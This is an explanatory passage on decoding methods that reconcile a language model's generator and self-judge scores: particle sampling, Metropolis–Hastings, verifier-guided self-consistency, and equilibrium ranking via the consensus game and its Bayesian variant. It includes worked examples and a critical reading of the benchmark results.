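Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, develop many partial answers (the particles) in parallel. Every so often, the judge scores each one, and the method draws a new set of the same size from them, with chances proportional to weights based on the scores. This tends to copy promising answers and drop poor ones. If four partial answers have weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the first gets an average of 1.6 copies and each of the others 0.8. Copies of the same answer can then diverge because the model samples their next tokens at random.

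After repeated copying, most of the answers share the same few beginnings. If the judge scored those beginnings too highly, the method has already discarded the alternatives.

Judging unfinished answers is also difficult, and a method can easily count the same score several times. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) sets out the standard formula, which avoids this by basing each weight on the change since the previous step. When the target is p(y) s(y), the weight is the new score divided by the old one. An answer that scored well earlier has already received extra copies, so it gets no further advantage unless its score improves.

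Cheng and colleagues' published formula instead uses the whole current score at each round. If their software does the same and resets the weights after copying, an answer that always scores twice as high as another gains a factor of two over it at every round, or 1,024 after ten rounds. Diversity would then fall much further than the target distribution requires.

### Rewriting whole answers

Metropolis–Hastings, a general method for sampling from a distribution, works with finished responses. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) adapted it to language models, using only the generator's probabilities. Cheng and colleagues replaced the acceptance rule with one that uses the judge:

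1. Generate a complete response y.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep the text before that point and have the model rewrite the rest. Call the result y′.
3. Replace y with y′ with probability min(1, s(y′) / s(y)). Otherwise keep y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The method always accepts a response with a higher score and sometimes accepts one with a lower score. Over many repetitions, the chance of ending on response y approaches p(y) s(y) / Z. The acceptance rule uses only s because the model already proposes responses in proportion to p.

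With one-word answers, each rewrite in the Australian example is a fresh sample. When the current answer is Sydney, the model proposes Canberra 40% of the time, and the method always accepts. When the current answer is Canberra, the model proposes Sydney 60% of the time, and the method accepts a quarter of those proposals (0.2 / 0.8), so it moves to Sydney 15% of the time. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when the method spends 73% of its time on Canberra and 27% on Sydney, the same proportions as the rescaled products.

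The target could also be the judge's score alone, without p. The acceptance rule would then have to divide each text's score by the generator's probability for that text. This probability is extremely low for long texts, so the rule would favour them whether or not they were correct. Cheng and colleagues calculated that the judge and the generator preferred the same response in 46% of proposed changes. In those cases, dividing by the generator's probability worked against the judge's preference, which was strong enough to prevail only 4% of the time.

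### One small model on one benchmark

Cheng and colleagues compared these methods on the 500 problems in MATH-500. They used two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a base model and a chat model further trained to follow instructions. Each version judged its own answers. For each problem, they drew 100 ordinary samples and ran 100 particles and 100 separate Metropolis–Hastings chains of ten steps each. Besides the judge's score, they tried three scores based on the generator's probabilities.

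The table shows the average accuracy of a single response and the number of distinct responses among 100. (These must be whole texts, since a model that is right 80% of the time can't give 100 different final answers.)

| Method | Base: accuracy | Base: distinct | Chat: accuracy | Chat: distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 48.8% | 98 | 80.1% | 100 |
| Particles, judge's score | 33.7% | 13 | 81.1% | 8 |
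| Metropolis–Hastings, judge's score | 55.2% | 100 | 81.5% | 100 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, fourth power of probability | 54.0% | 100 | 80.9% | 100 |

On the base model, Metropolis–Hastings with the judge's score gained 6.4 points, while the particle method lost 15.1. Most of the 6.4-point gain doesn't depend on the judge, since using the fourth power of the generator's own probability gained 5.2 points without it. On the chat model, all of the differences were small.

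The comparison also doesn't account for the extra computation. If the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere in the text, each rewrite regenerates half a response on average. Ten rewrites plus the original then require as much generated text as six ordinary samples, in addition to the judge's queries. A six-sample vote would be a fairer baseline than one sample. Cheng and colleagues report no running times or token counts.

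The judge's score was also the best weight for a vote over the ordinary samples. Adding a countdown before the verdict improved the choice of a single best response by about 9 points on the base model but made no clear difference to the weighted vote.

Cheng and colleagues caution that larger models may be better calibrated, which could help the judge, and that mathematics suits self-evaluation because answers are easy to check. They also used a basic particle method and didn't try longer Metropolis–Hastings chains. *Sampling for Quality* combines a particle method with Metropolis–Hastings moves, which restore the diversity that copying particles removes.

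### Guidance from a separate verifier

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, apply similar ideas with a separate verifier. In their main experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B writes the solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade steps of mathematical reasoning judges them. Another trained model predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Because these two models may have knowledge that the generator lacks, the results can't show how well a model reconciles its own two scores, but they do compare different ways of using a judge.

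At each step, the generator proposes a continuation. The method accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α, where V is the verifier's score for the step, Q is the predicted chance of success and α controls how much the two scores count. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions in this way and takes a plain vote. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was:

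| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% |
| Plain vote, 25 samples | 56.2% |
| Vote weighted by the verifier, 25 samples | 59.4% |
| Beam search guided by V | 46.0% |
| Beam search guided by Q, then a vote | 60.7% |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency (α = 10) | 63.1% |

Beam search guided only by the correctness of each step did worse than a single sample. In one example, the task was to find how many consecutive terms of a sequence could be prime. The search wrote out formulas for term after term, up to the 21st. Every step was correct and had a near-perfect score, but none brought it closer to an answer.

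The random element preserved more variety than beam search and improved coverage, which reweighting finished samples can't do. On 100 problems from MATH, at least one of five solutions was correct for 80 problems with ordinary sampling, 78 with beam search guided by V, and 85 with the new method at α = 5. On 100 olympiad problems, the numbers were 46, 43 and 52.

However, Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that using a separate verifier to weight 25 votes takes almost six times as much computation as counting them. A weighted vote over 5 samples takes slightly more computation than a plain vote over 25. The smaller weighted vote was more accurate on MATH, 78.0% against 76.5%, but the verifier's training data came from the same source as those problems. The larger plain vote was more accurate on the other four benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on one of them.

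The verifier's mistakes also carry over to the answers. One science question was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The correct answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions that answered no on the grounds that "pink" is unrelated in meaning to either word. A plain vote returned the right answer, but the weighted vote and the guided search both returned the wrong one.

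## Equilibrium ranking: a game between generator and judge

Equilibrium ranking changes the generator's and the judge's scores before it ranks the candidates, whereas products and weighted votes combine the scores without changing them.

Jacob and colleagues wanted the outcome to be coherent (generator and judge agree) and reasonable (both stay as close as possible to their original behaviour). The rules of a game make the outcome coherent, and a penalty on large changes keeps it reasonable. The language model supplies the original probabilities and takes no further part in the game. The two players are tables of numbers that the software updates with a formula.

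### The consensus game

Each round of the consensus game has four steps:

1. A fair coin toss selects a hidden label, "correct" or "incorrect".
2. The generator sees the label and sends one candidate from the pool.
3. The judge sees the candidate but not the label, and guesses the label.
4. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A player's policy is its table of probabilities. Let π_G(y | v) be the probability that the generator sends candidate y when the label is v, and π_D(v | y) the probability that the judge guesses v after seeing y. (D stands for discriminator. The question x stays the same throughout, so the notation leaves it out.) Both players have the same expected payoff:

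u = ½ Σ_v Σ_y π_G(y | v) π_D(v | y).

In the Australian example, the generator names Canberra with probability 0.4 when the label is "correct". Suppose it also names Sydney with probability 0.4 when the label is "incorrect", so it tends to get both requests wrong. The judge gives each city the right label with probability 0.8. When the hidden label is "correct", the judge guesses it with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The result is the same when the label is "incorrect", so the expected payoff is 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 the judge would get by guessing at random.

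### Many ways to agree

The usual solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In one equilibrium of the consensus game, the generator sends Canberra for "correct" and Sydney for "incorrect", and the judge labels them the same way. Both players then get the maximum score of 1 in every round.

The generator and judge also score 1 in every round if they swap the two cities. The payoff depends only on whether the guess matches the hidden label, not on whether the answer is true. Agreeing that Sydney is the capital is therefore as good an equilibrium as agreeing on Canberra.

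The number of such equilibria grows quickly with the number of candidates. The players earn the full payoff with any division of the candidates into a "correct" group and an "incorrect" group, as long as both use the same division and neither group is empty. Four candidates allow 2⁴ − 2 = 14 divisions. If exactly one candidate is right, only one of these divisions labels all four accurately. In other equilibria, the players communicate nothing. For example, if the generator always sends Sydney and the judge always guesses "correct", they score 0.5 on average, and neither can improve on that alone. Zhang and colleagues, who later designed a Bayesian variant, also prove that the game has more than one equilibrium.

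This abundance is typical of signalling games, which go back to the philosopher David Lewis. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender knows the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an action. Both gain if the action suits the state. Lewis analysed a convention as what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem". Driving on the right, for example, works because everyone does it, and driving on the left would work equally well.

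The arbitrariness does no harm for Lewis's signals, since two people can agree to give either meaning to a red flag and the other to a blue flag. In the consensus game, the signals are answers to a factual question, so only some conventions match the facts. Something other than the payoff has to favour those conventions.

### A penalty for moving away from the original policies

Jacob and colleagues based their remedy on research into Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's cooperation. Athul Paul Jacob had worked on Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program. The idea of using a game to improve a language model came from that project, according to Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* (2024).

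Diplomacy programs face a similar problem of too many possible conventions. A program trained only by playing against itself may cooperate in ways no human player would recognise. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compare this to language, since such a program would almost certainly not arrive at English if it had to invent a way to communicate.

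Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, addressed this by keeping the program close to human play. They trained a policy to imitate human players, then had the program choose moves that would score well, with a penalty for departing from that policy. With a moderate penalty, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as high in play. The consensus game uses the language model's original probabilities in place of the imitation policy.

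The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a policy π has moved from its starting policy π^(1):

D(π ‖ π^(1)) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π^(1)(y)).

The logarithm is natural, and the divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the generator's probability for Canberra rises from 0.4 to 0.99, the divergence is 0.99 log(0.99 / 0.4) + 0.01 log(0.01 / 0.6), or about 0.86.

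The generator has a separate decision for each label, and the judge has one for each candidate. With the penalty, their payoffs for these decisions are:

U_G(v) = ½ Σ_y π_G(y | v) π_D(v | y) − λ_G D(π_G(· | v) ‖ π_G^(1)(· | v))

U_D(y) = ½ Σ_v π_G(y | v) π_D(v | y) − λ_D D(π_D(· | y) ‖ π_D^(1)(· | y))

The weights λ_G and λ_D set the strength of the penalty. When they are zero, only agreement counts, and when they are very high, the players barely move from where they started.

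### The starting policies

The starting policies are rescaled versions of the model's raw probabilities:

π_G^(1)(y | v) ∝ P(y | x, v) / Σ_v′ P(y | x, v′)

π_D^(1)(v | y) ∝ P(v | x, y) / Σ_y′ P(v | x, y′)

The symbol ∝ means that a final rescaling makes the generator's probabilities add up to 1 over the candidates and the judge's add up to 1 over the two labels.

The generator's formula is the contrast between the "correct" and "incorrect" prompts described earlier. The judge's formula compensates for a tendency to say yes or no. The weak judge from the discussion of products gave "correct" a probability of 0.6 for Canberra and 0.5 for Sydney. Canberra therefore has 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.545 of the total probability for "correct" and 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.444 of the total for "incorrect". Rescaling these two shares to sum to 1 gives Canberra a starting value of 0.55, and the same steps give Sydney 0.45.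 Even a judge that accepts almost anything, with raw scores of 0.95 for Canberra and 0.90 for Sydney, would start at 0.61 and 0.42.

This step changes nothing in the main example, because the relevant sums are already 1.

### How the policies change

Jacob and colleagues look for an equilibrium with piKL, the algorithm from the 2021 Diplomacy work. It belongs to a family of methods that keep regret low. A player's regret is the total payoff the best fixed policy would have earned against the other player's actual moves, minus the total payoff the player earned. Suppose the judge labels each city correctly 80% of the time, and the generator picks cities at random for 100 rounds. If we ignore the penalty, the generator earns about 50 points. It would have earned about 80 by always sending the right city for the label, so its regret is about 30.

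In a game with hidden information, a player can keep its overall regret low by keeping regret low at each decision separately. The example has four decisions: what to send for each of the two labels, and how to label each of the two cities.

For every decision, the algorithm tracks how well each choice has paid on average over the t rounds so far:

Q_G^(t)(y | v) = (1 / 2t) Σ_{τ=1..t} π_D^(τ)(v | y)

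Q_D^(t)(v | y) = (1 / 2t) Σ_{τ=1..t} π_G^(τ)(y | v)

Sending Canberra for "correct" has a high Q if the judge has usually accepted Canberra. The players then update their policies:

π_G^(t+1)(y | v) ∝ exp{ [Q_G^(t)(y | v) + λ_G log π_G^(1)(y | v)] / [1 / (η_G t) + λ_G] }

π_D^(t+1)(v | y) ∝ exp{ [Q_D^(t)(v | y) + λ_D log π_D^(1)(v | y)] / [1 / (η_D t) + λ_D] }

In each numerator, Q pulls the policy towards choices that have led to agreement, and the logarithm pulls it back towards the starting policy. The denominator controls how sharply the policy favours the better choices. It is large at first, which makes all choices nearly equally likely, and shrinks towards λ as t grows. The learning rates η_G and η_D determine how quickly it shrinks.

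In their main experiments, Jacob and colleagues set all four parameters to 0.1 and ran 5,000 iterations, without tuning the values for each test. The final policies give two possible rankings, one by the generator's π_G(y | correct) and one by the judge's π_D(correct | y). With two candidates, as in the example, both rankings put the same candidate first if the players have reached a clear consensus.

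Most of the computation goes into getting the starting probabilities from the model. Each candidate needs a score under each of the two generator prompts and a verdict from the judge, so a four-option question requires eight generator scores and four verdicts. The game then runs without further model queries. Each iteration took about 40 microseconds on average, mostly with four candidates, so 5,000 iterations take about 0.2 seconds. The work per iteration grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

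### The example, update by update

In the first update, the generator's Q for "correct" is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 for Canberra and 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 for Sydney. The denominator is 1 / (0.1 × 1) + 0.1 = 10.1. The exponents are then

- Canberra: (0.4 + 0.1 log 0.4) / 10.1 = 0.031
- Sydney: (0.1 + 0.1 log 0.6) / 10.1 = 0.005

After exponentiating and rescaling, Canberra has a probability of 0.506. The same calculation takes the judge from 0.8 to 0.501. A single update has therefore wiped out nearly all of the difference between the cities in both tables. The original preferences survive in the logarithms, which stay in the formula throughout, and in the first term of each average. As the denominator shrinks, they regain influence:

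| Updates | Generator: Canberra, given "correct" | Judge: "correct", given Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.986 | 0.997 |

For the first few dozen updates, the generator's probability of sending Canberra for "correct" stays almost exactly at one half, while the judge increasingly favours Canberra. This answer then earns the generator a higher reward, so it sends Canberra more often, which strengthens the judge's preference. Both end up ranking Canberra first.

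### Two stable solutions

To find where the policies can settle, hold the judge's policy fixed and ask which generator policy has the highest payoff U_G(v). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one candidate to another brings no gain, so the quantity

½ π_D(v | y) − λ_G log(π_G(y | v) / π_G^(1)(y | v))

must be the same for every candidate y. Solving for π_G, and doing the same for the judge, gives

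π_G(y | v) ∝ π_G^(1)(y | v) exp(π_D(v | y) / (2λ_G))

π_D(v | y) ∝ π_D^(1)(v | y) exp(π_G(y | v) / (2λ_D)).

The update formulas lead to the same conditions. Once the policies have been stable for long enough, 1 / (ηt) is close to zero and each Q is close to half the other player's current probability.

In the example, each solution treats the two cities as mirror images, so two numbers describe it. Let g be the generator's probability for Canberra given "correct", and d the judge's probability for "correct" given Canberra. With both λs at 0.1, the conditions become

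log(g / (1 − g)) = log(0.4 / 0.6) + 5(2d − 1)

log(d / (1 − d)) = log(0.8 / 0.2) + 5(2g − 1).

One solution is g ≈ 0.990 and d ≈ 0.998, a consensus on Canberra. As a check, substituting d = 0.998 into the first equation makes the right side −0.41 + 4.98 = 4.57, which corresponds to g = 0.990.

Another solution is at about g = 0.006 and d = 0.028. Here the generator almost always sends Sydney when asked for a correct answer, and the judge almost always accepts it. This false consensus is also stable, because the players return to it after a small disturbance. A third solution, at about g = 0.353 and d = 0.480, is unstable, so even the smallest disturbance moves the players towards agreement on one of the cities.

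The false consensus survives the penalty because a player that abandoned it while the other did not would lower its own payoff. At that solution, the judge's payoff U_D for Canberra is 0.34. If the judge returned to its original judgment of Canberra, it would incur no penalty, but its payoff would fall to 0.10. The generator now sends Canberra almost only when the label is "incorrect", so a judge that calls Canberra correct is usually wrong about the label.

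The two stable solutions are not equally good. The table shows the expected payoff for agreement, first alone and then after subtracting the penalties for all four decisions:

| Policies | g | d | Agreement | Agreement minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Consensus on Canberra | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Consensus on Sydney | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

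The false consensus on Sydney scores lower mainly because of the penalty for how far the judge has to move to reach it. But its score of 0.58 is still higher than the starting score, and no small change to the policies improves on it. The players can therefore still reach it, depending on where they start and how they update their policies.

The same is true of signalling games more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evolutionary models by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which a population nearly always arrives at some signalling convention, and its initial tendencies alone determine which one.

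### What the penalty can rule out

The penalty does exclude some false agreements. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a question about Barack Obama's birthplace, where the players might otherwise agree on an answer like "Delhi". At equilibrium, the other player's probability lies between 0 and 1, so with λ at 0.1 the exponential can favour one candidate over another by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. If the generator's starting policy gives Honolulu 0.8 and Delhi 0.0001, a ratio of 8,000, Honolulu stays ahead whatever the judge does. The penalty can't exclude Sydney, because it started ahead of Canberra in the generator's policy and only four to one behind in the judge's.

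In the Australian example, a stronger penalty eliminates the Sydney consensus once both λs exceed about 0.155. With both at 0.2, the only solution is about g = 0.87 and d = 0.96. But if both λs exceed about 0.74, the players hardly move from their initial preferences. The generator still prefers Sydney and the judge still prefers Canberra, so the game no longer resolves their disagreement.

Another option is to penalise the judge more than the generator. With λ_G at 0.1 and λ_D at 1, the judge stays near its starting point and the generator moves towards it, and they end at about g = 0.96 and d = 0.86. This works here because the judge was right. Choosing the weights this way requires knowing which of the two is more reliable.

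### A weaker judge

The published updates reached Canberra in the example, but they can also end on the wrong answer. Suppose the generator is unchanged but the judge is the weak one, which starts at 0.55 for Canberra and 0.45 for Sydney. All parameters are again 0.1.

The first update again brings both players' probabilities close to one half. This time the generator's preference for Sydney (odds of 1.5 to 1) is stronger than the judge's preference for Canberra (about 1.2 to 1). After a few hundred updates, both players favour Sydney. After 5,000, the generator gives Canberra a probability of about 0.01 when asked for a correct answer, and the judge gives it about 0.02. Equilibrium ranking returns Sydney with near-certainty, although the judge initially favoured Canberra and neither player initially had a strong preference.

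A consensus on Canberra is still a stable solution with the weak judge, but the updates don't lead there. Multiplying the original scores would have picked the same cities as the game in these two cases, Sydney with the weak judge and Canberra with the strong one. The main difference is that the game's final probabilities are far more extreme. A probability of 0.99 after the game reflects how strongly the players have reinforced each other, so it isn't an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

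### What the guarantees cover

Appendix A of the paper by Jacob and colleagues lists three properties of the updates, drawn largely from earlier work on piKL and on games in general.

The first, from Bakhtin and colleagues, is that each player's regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The players' average behaviour therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. If a device recommends a move to each player, its recommendations form a coarse correlated equilibrium when no player could expect to gain by deciding in advance to ignore them. For instance, leaving the penalty aside, suppose a coin toss determines whether both players treat Canberra or Sydney as correct. They always agree and score 1, while a player who ignored the coin would match the other only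 half the time. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the players call Sydney the capital in half of the rounds.

The appendix also bounds the average policies' divergence from the starting policies. As the number of rounds grows, this bound approaches 1 / λ, which is 10 at the published setting. That is too loose to matter in the example, where the divergence would be only log(1 / 0.4) = 0.92 if the generator became certain of Canberra and log(1 / 0.2) = 1.61 if the judge became certain of the wrong label. A policy that settles entirely on one candidate exceeds the bound only if that candidate's starting probability was below e^−10, or about 0.00005.

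These last two results concern averages over all rounds, whereas equilibrium ranking uses the policies from the end of the process. The 2021 Diplomacy program used the average policy, and its designers proved that this average approximates a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. That proof does not cover the consensus game, in which both players gain together.

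In the conference version of the paper, Jacob and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee that the final policies converge, although they report good convergence in practice. They also point out that the consensus game is a potential game, which means that a single quantity rises whenever a player changes its policy to its own advantage. Here that quantity is the payoff for agreement minus all the penalties, as in the last column of the table of solutions. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, studied a related family of updates in potential games, and Jacob and colleagues cite that work as a reason to expect convergence.

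Convergence can be slow, however. In a case study by Zhang and colleagues, the two players kept changing their preferred candidates and needed about 3,000 rounds to agree. Even a proof of convergence would not show which equilibrium the players reach. In the Australian example, the quantity that the updates increase has one peak at Canberra and a lower one at Sydney. Because the updates never decrease it, they can stop at either peak.

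## What equilibrium ranking gained in tests

Jacob and colleagues tested equilibrium ranking in 2023 on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so the candidate pool was the list of options, usually four. Besides MMLU and HHH, they used ARC (school science questions, split into Easy and Challenge parts) and RACE (reading-comprehension questions from middle and high school English exams). Two tests had no options, so the model generated its own candidates, sampling 10 short answers per question for TruthfulQA and 20 worked solutions per problem for GSM8K.

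The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly with four ways of ranking the options. "Generator" ranks them by the raw probability of each answer. "Contrast" compares each answer's probabilities under the "correct" and "incorrect" prompts, and "Judge" uses the judge's rescaled score. The game starts from the "Contrast" and "Judge" policies, and "Game" is the judge's final policy.

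| Test | Model | Generator | Contrast | Judge | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU | 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 7B | 68.2 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 71.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 13B | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13B | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-Middle | 7B | 57.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 63.5 |
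| RACE-Middle | 13B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| RACE-High | 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| RACE-High | 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH | 7B | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| HHH | 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

Ranking by the generator's final policy instead changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

### How much came from the game itself

Over the twelve rows, equilibrium ranking scored about 8 points higher than the generator on average. The contrast alone, before the game, gained 4.2 points, slightly more than half of the improvement. On ARC-Challenge with the 7B model, the contrast raised accuracy from 47.3% to 56.5%, and the game added only 1.8 points. On RACE-High with the 13B model, the contrast gained 11.0 points and the game added 3.9.

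Correcting for wording with the contrast gained almost nothing on MMLU. This may be because, in the test's usual format, the model answers with a letter from A to D, so an unusually worded option is at no disadvantage.

Equilibrium ranking also uses the judge's scores, which the contrast doesn't, so a stricter comparison is with the better of the two starting policies on each test. Equilibrium ranking beat that policy in ten of the twelve rows, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. This is the best evidence for the method, because a user wouldn't know in advance which starting policy was better. Even on ARC-Easy, where the 7B judge was 17 points less accurate than the contrast, equilibrium ranking scored 2 points more than the contrast.

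But some or all of the last few points might come from the rescaled scores being better than the raw ones, however one combines them. The product baseline that Jacob and colleagues tested multiplies the raw scores. They didn't try multiplying the two starting policies, which would use the same information as the game without any rounds of play, so their experiments can't exclude this simpler explanation.

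### Where it did not help

On MMLU, the 7B judge alone scored 40.4%, slightly more than the game's 39.9%, so most of the game's large gain over the generator came from asking the model to judge.

With the 13B model, the game lowered accuracy on HHH to 61.1%, from the judge's 69.2%. The prompts for this test described a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant and its opposite, and ranking answers by the contrast between them was less accurate than using the raw generator. With equal penalties on both players, this weak starting policy pulled the judge towards worse answers.

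Jacob and colleagues then changed the penalty weights to 0.01 for the generator and 1.0 for the judge, and accuracy rose to 70.6%. With these weights the judge hardly changes, so the result is close to using the judge alone. If the test has 221 questions, as a later paper that uses it reports, the judge got 153 right, the original game 135 and the retuned game 156. The retuned game got only three more right than the judge. Jacob and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for choosing the weights.

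The TruthfulQA results are reported as BLEU accuracy, the share of answers whose wording overlaps more with reference true answers than with reference false ones. With the 7B model, every reranking method scored between 34.2% and 34.9%, against 33.4% for taking the most probable token at each step. With the 13B model, the judge scored 39.1%, and the game scored 38.6% or 39.8%, depending on which player's final policy ranked the answers. The standard deviations over five runs were 1.4 to 2.2 points, so these differences could be noise.

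On GSM8K, each method's scores served as weights in a vote over the 20 solutions. The game's judge reached 15.1% accuracy with the 7B model and 23.0% with the 13B model, while a plain majority vote reached 14.7% and 22.5%. These gains are about the size of the variation between runs. Ranking by the generator's final policy did worse than the plain majority vote with the 7B model, at 13.0%.

According to MIT News' *Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models* (2024), the method struggled with maths word problems because the system couldn't generate wrong answers. The 7B results fit this explanation, since the contrast, which depends on the "incorrect" prompt, also did worse than the vote. But with the 13B model, the contrast scored highest of all the methods, at 23.1%.

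### The comparison with much larger models

In the most widely repeated result, LLaMA-7B with equilibrium ranking outperformed models many times its size. It scored 58.3% on ARC-Challenge, against 56.0% for LLaMA-65B and 53.0% for Google's PaLM-540B. On RACE-High it scored 56.4%, against 51.6% for LLaMA-65B and 49.1% for PaLM-540B.

However, the figures for the larger models come from their own papers, and only the small model used the new scoring method. With the contrast alone, LLaMA-7B scored 56.5% on ARC-Challenge and 53.1% on RACE-High, already ahead of both large models. A fair test would also apply the contrast and the game to LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, which might gain just as much.

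The same scoring method can give different results when different teams run it. For LLaMA-7B's generator on ARC-Easy, the model's developers reported 72.8%, while Jacob and colleagues got 68.2% with their own software. The developers' figure is also higher than the 71.5% for equilibrium ranking. The comparison with PaLM therefore shows how strongly the scoring method affects a benchmark result, but not that the smaller model is better at answering questions.

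On MMLU, putting five worked examples in the prompt also helped LLaMA-13B at least as much as equilibrium ranking did, with less compute. The model scored 46.9% with the examples and no game, against 45.1% with equilibrium ranking and no examples.

### The Bayesian Decoding Game

Zhang and colleagues proposed a variant in 2024 called the Bayesian Decoding Game. Its players score 1 if they rank all the candidates in the same order, and 0 otherwise. They can agree on any order, so a game with n candidates has n! equilibria, which is 24 for four candidates and 3,628,800 for ten. The consensus game had only 14 ways to divide four candidates into correct and incorrect ones, so the new payoff by itself makes the problem of arbitrary agreement worse.

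Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty equal to the largest difference between the two players' probabilities for any candidate, so the players no longer get the full payoff just for ranking the candidates in the same order. They still get it if they assign the same wrong probabilities, so the starting policies and the updates again have to move them towards the correct answer.

The update rule differs from the original in two ways. In the notation used earlier, the generator's next policy is

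π_G^(t+1)(y | v) ∝ exp{ [½ π_D^(t)(v | y) + λ_G log π_G^(t)(y | v)] / [1 / (η_G t) + λ_G] },

and the judge's rule has the same form. The generator responds to the judge's policy in the last round, not to its average over all rounds. It is also pulled towards its own previous policy, where the original formula used its starting policy.

This weakens the tie to the model's original scores. Each update multiplies the previous logarithm by ληt / (1 + ληt), which is only about 0.01 in the first round if λ and η are both 0.1. The starting policy therefore survives only through its effect on the first few rounds. (An appendix to the paper gives a different version of the rule, which keeps the starting policy.)

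The game stops once the generator and judge rank the answers in the same order and their probabilities differ by less than a threshold σ. In the Australian example, the first update is the same as in the original game because the average covers only one round. After this update, the generator gives Canberra a probability of 0.506 and the judge gives it 0.501. Both now rank Canberra first, and if σ is 0.01, the game ends after one update.

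Zhang and colleagues report that their game reaches agreement about 30 times faster than the original, typically within 100 rounds. This may be partly because it can stop at a slight preference. The practical benefit is small, since 3,000 rounds of the original take about 0.12 seconds at the speed Jacob and colleagues measured.

### A second check for ambiguous answers

After the game, Zhang and colleagues label the top half of the candidates correct and the bottom half incorrect. Candidates near the middle may be on the wrong side, so a second score, which they call disambiguity, is used to find the doubtful ones. They leave the choice of this score open. One of the text measures they list is how close the answer is in meaning to the question. If c(y) is a candidate's score from the game and A(y) its disambiguity, its reliability is

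R(y) = w A(y) + (1 − w) c(y).

The method raises the weight w from zero until a candidate labelled incorrect overtakes one labelled correct. The candidates that swap places are called "specious", meaning plausible but misleading.

Suppose the second and third of four answers have game scores of 0.27 and 0.23, and disambiguity scores of 0.3 and 0.7. They change places when w, the weight on the disambiguity score, reaches 0.04 / 0.44, or about 0.09, so a small weight is enough to make both answers' ranks uncertain. If the game scores were 0.35 and 0.15, w would have to reach 0.33.

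Cutting the list in half is crude because most multiple-choice questions have one correct option. It can also fail when most candidates are right. In one of the paper's examples, six of ten solutions to a geometry problem give the correct area. The Bayesian game ranks those six above the other four, while the original game ranks a wrong solution sixth and a right one seventh. But a cut after fifth place would still label one of the six correct solutions incorrect.

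### Gains and losses against the original

The benchmark results rank answers by the judge's final policy, so they measure the game without the second check:

| Test | 7B: original | 7B: Bayesian | 13B: original | 13B: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.9% | 40.5% | 45.1% | 46.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.5% | 75.3% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.3% | 59.6% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| RACE-High | 56.4% | 57.7% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
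| TruthfulQA | 34.3% | 35.1% | 38.6% | 40.0% |
| GSM8K | 15.1% | 15.8% | 23.0% | 22.7% |

The Bayesian game did better than the original game in ten of the twelve comparisons. Its average lead on the four multiple-choice tests was 1.1 points. However, Zhang and colleagues took the original game's benchmark scores from the earlier paper and ran that game themselves only to compare how the two converge. The largest gain, 3.8 points on ARC-Easy with the 7B model, is smaller than the 4.6-point difference between two measurements of the plain generator on that test. The improvement may be real, but differences in prompts or software could also produce gains of this size.

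The ARC-Easy score of 78.1% was also compared with PaLM-540B's 76.6%. *Strategic LLM Decoding Through Bayesian Games* (Zhang, 2025) repeats this comparison, which has the same weakness as the earlier one because PaLM's score comes from a different method of ranking answers.

### Does the original lack a convergence guarantee?

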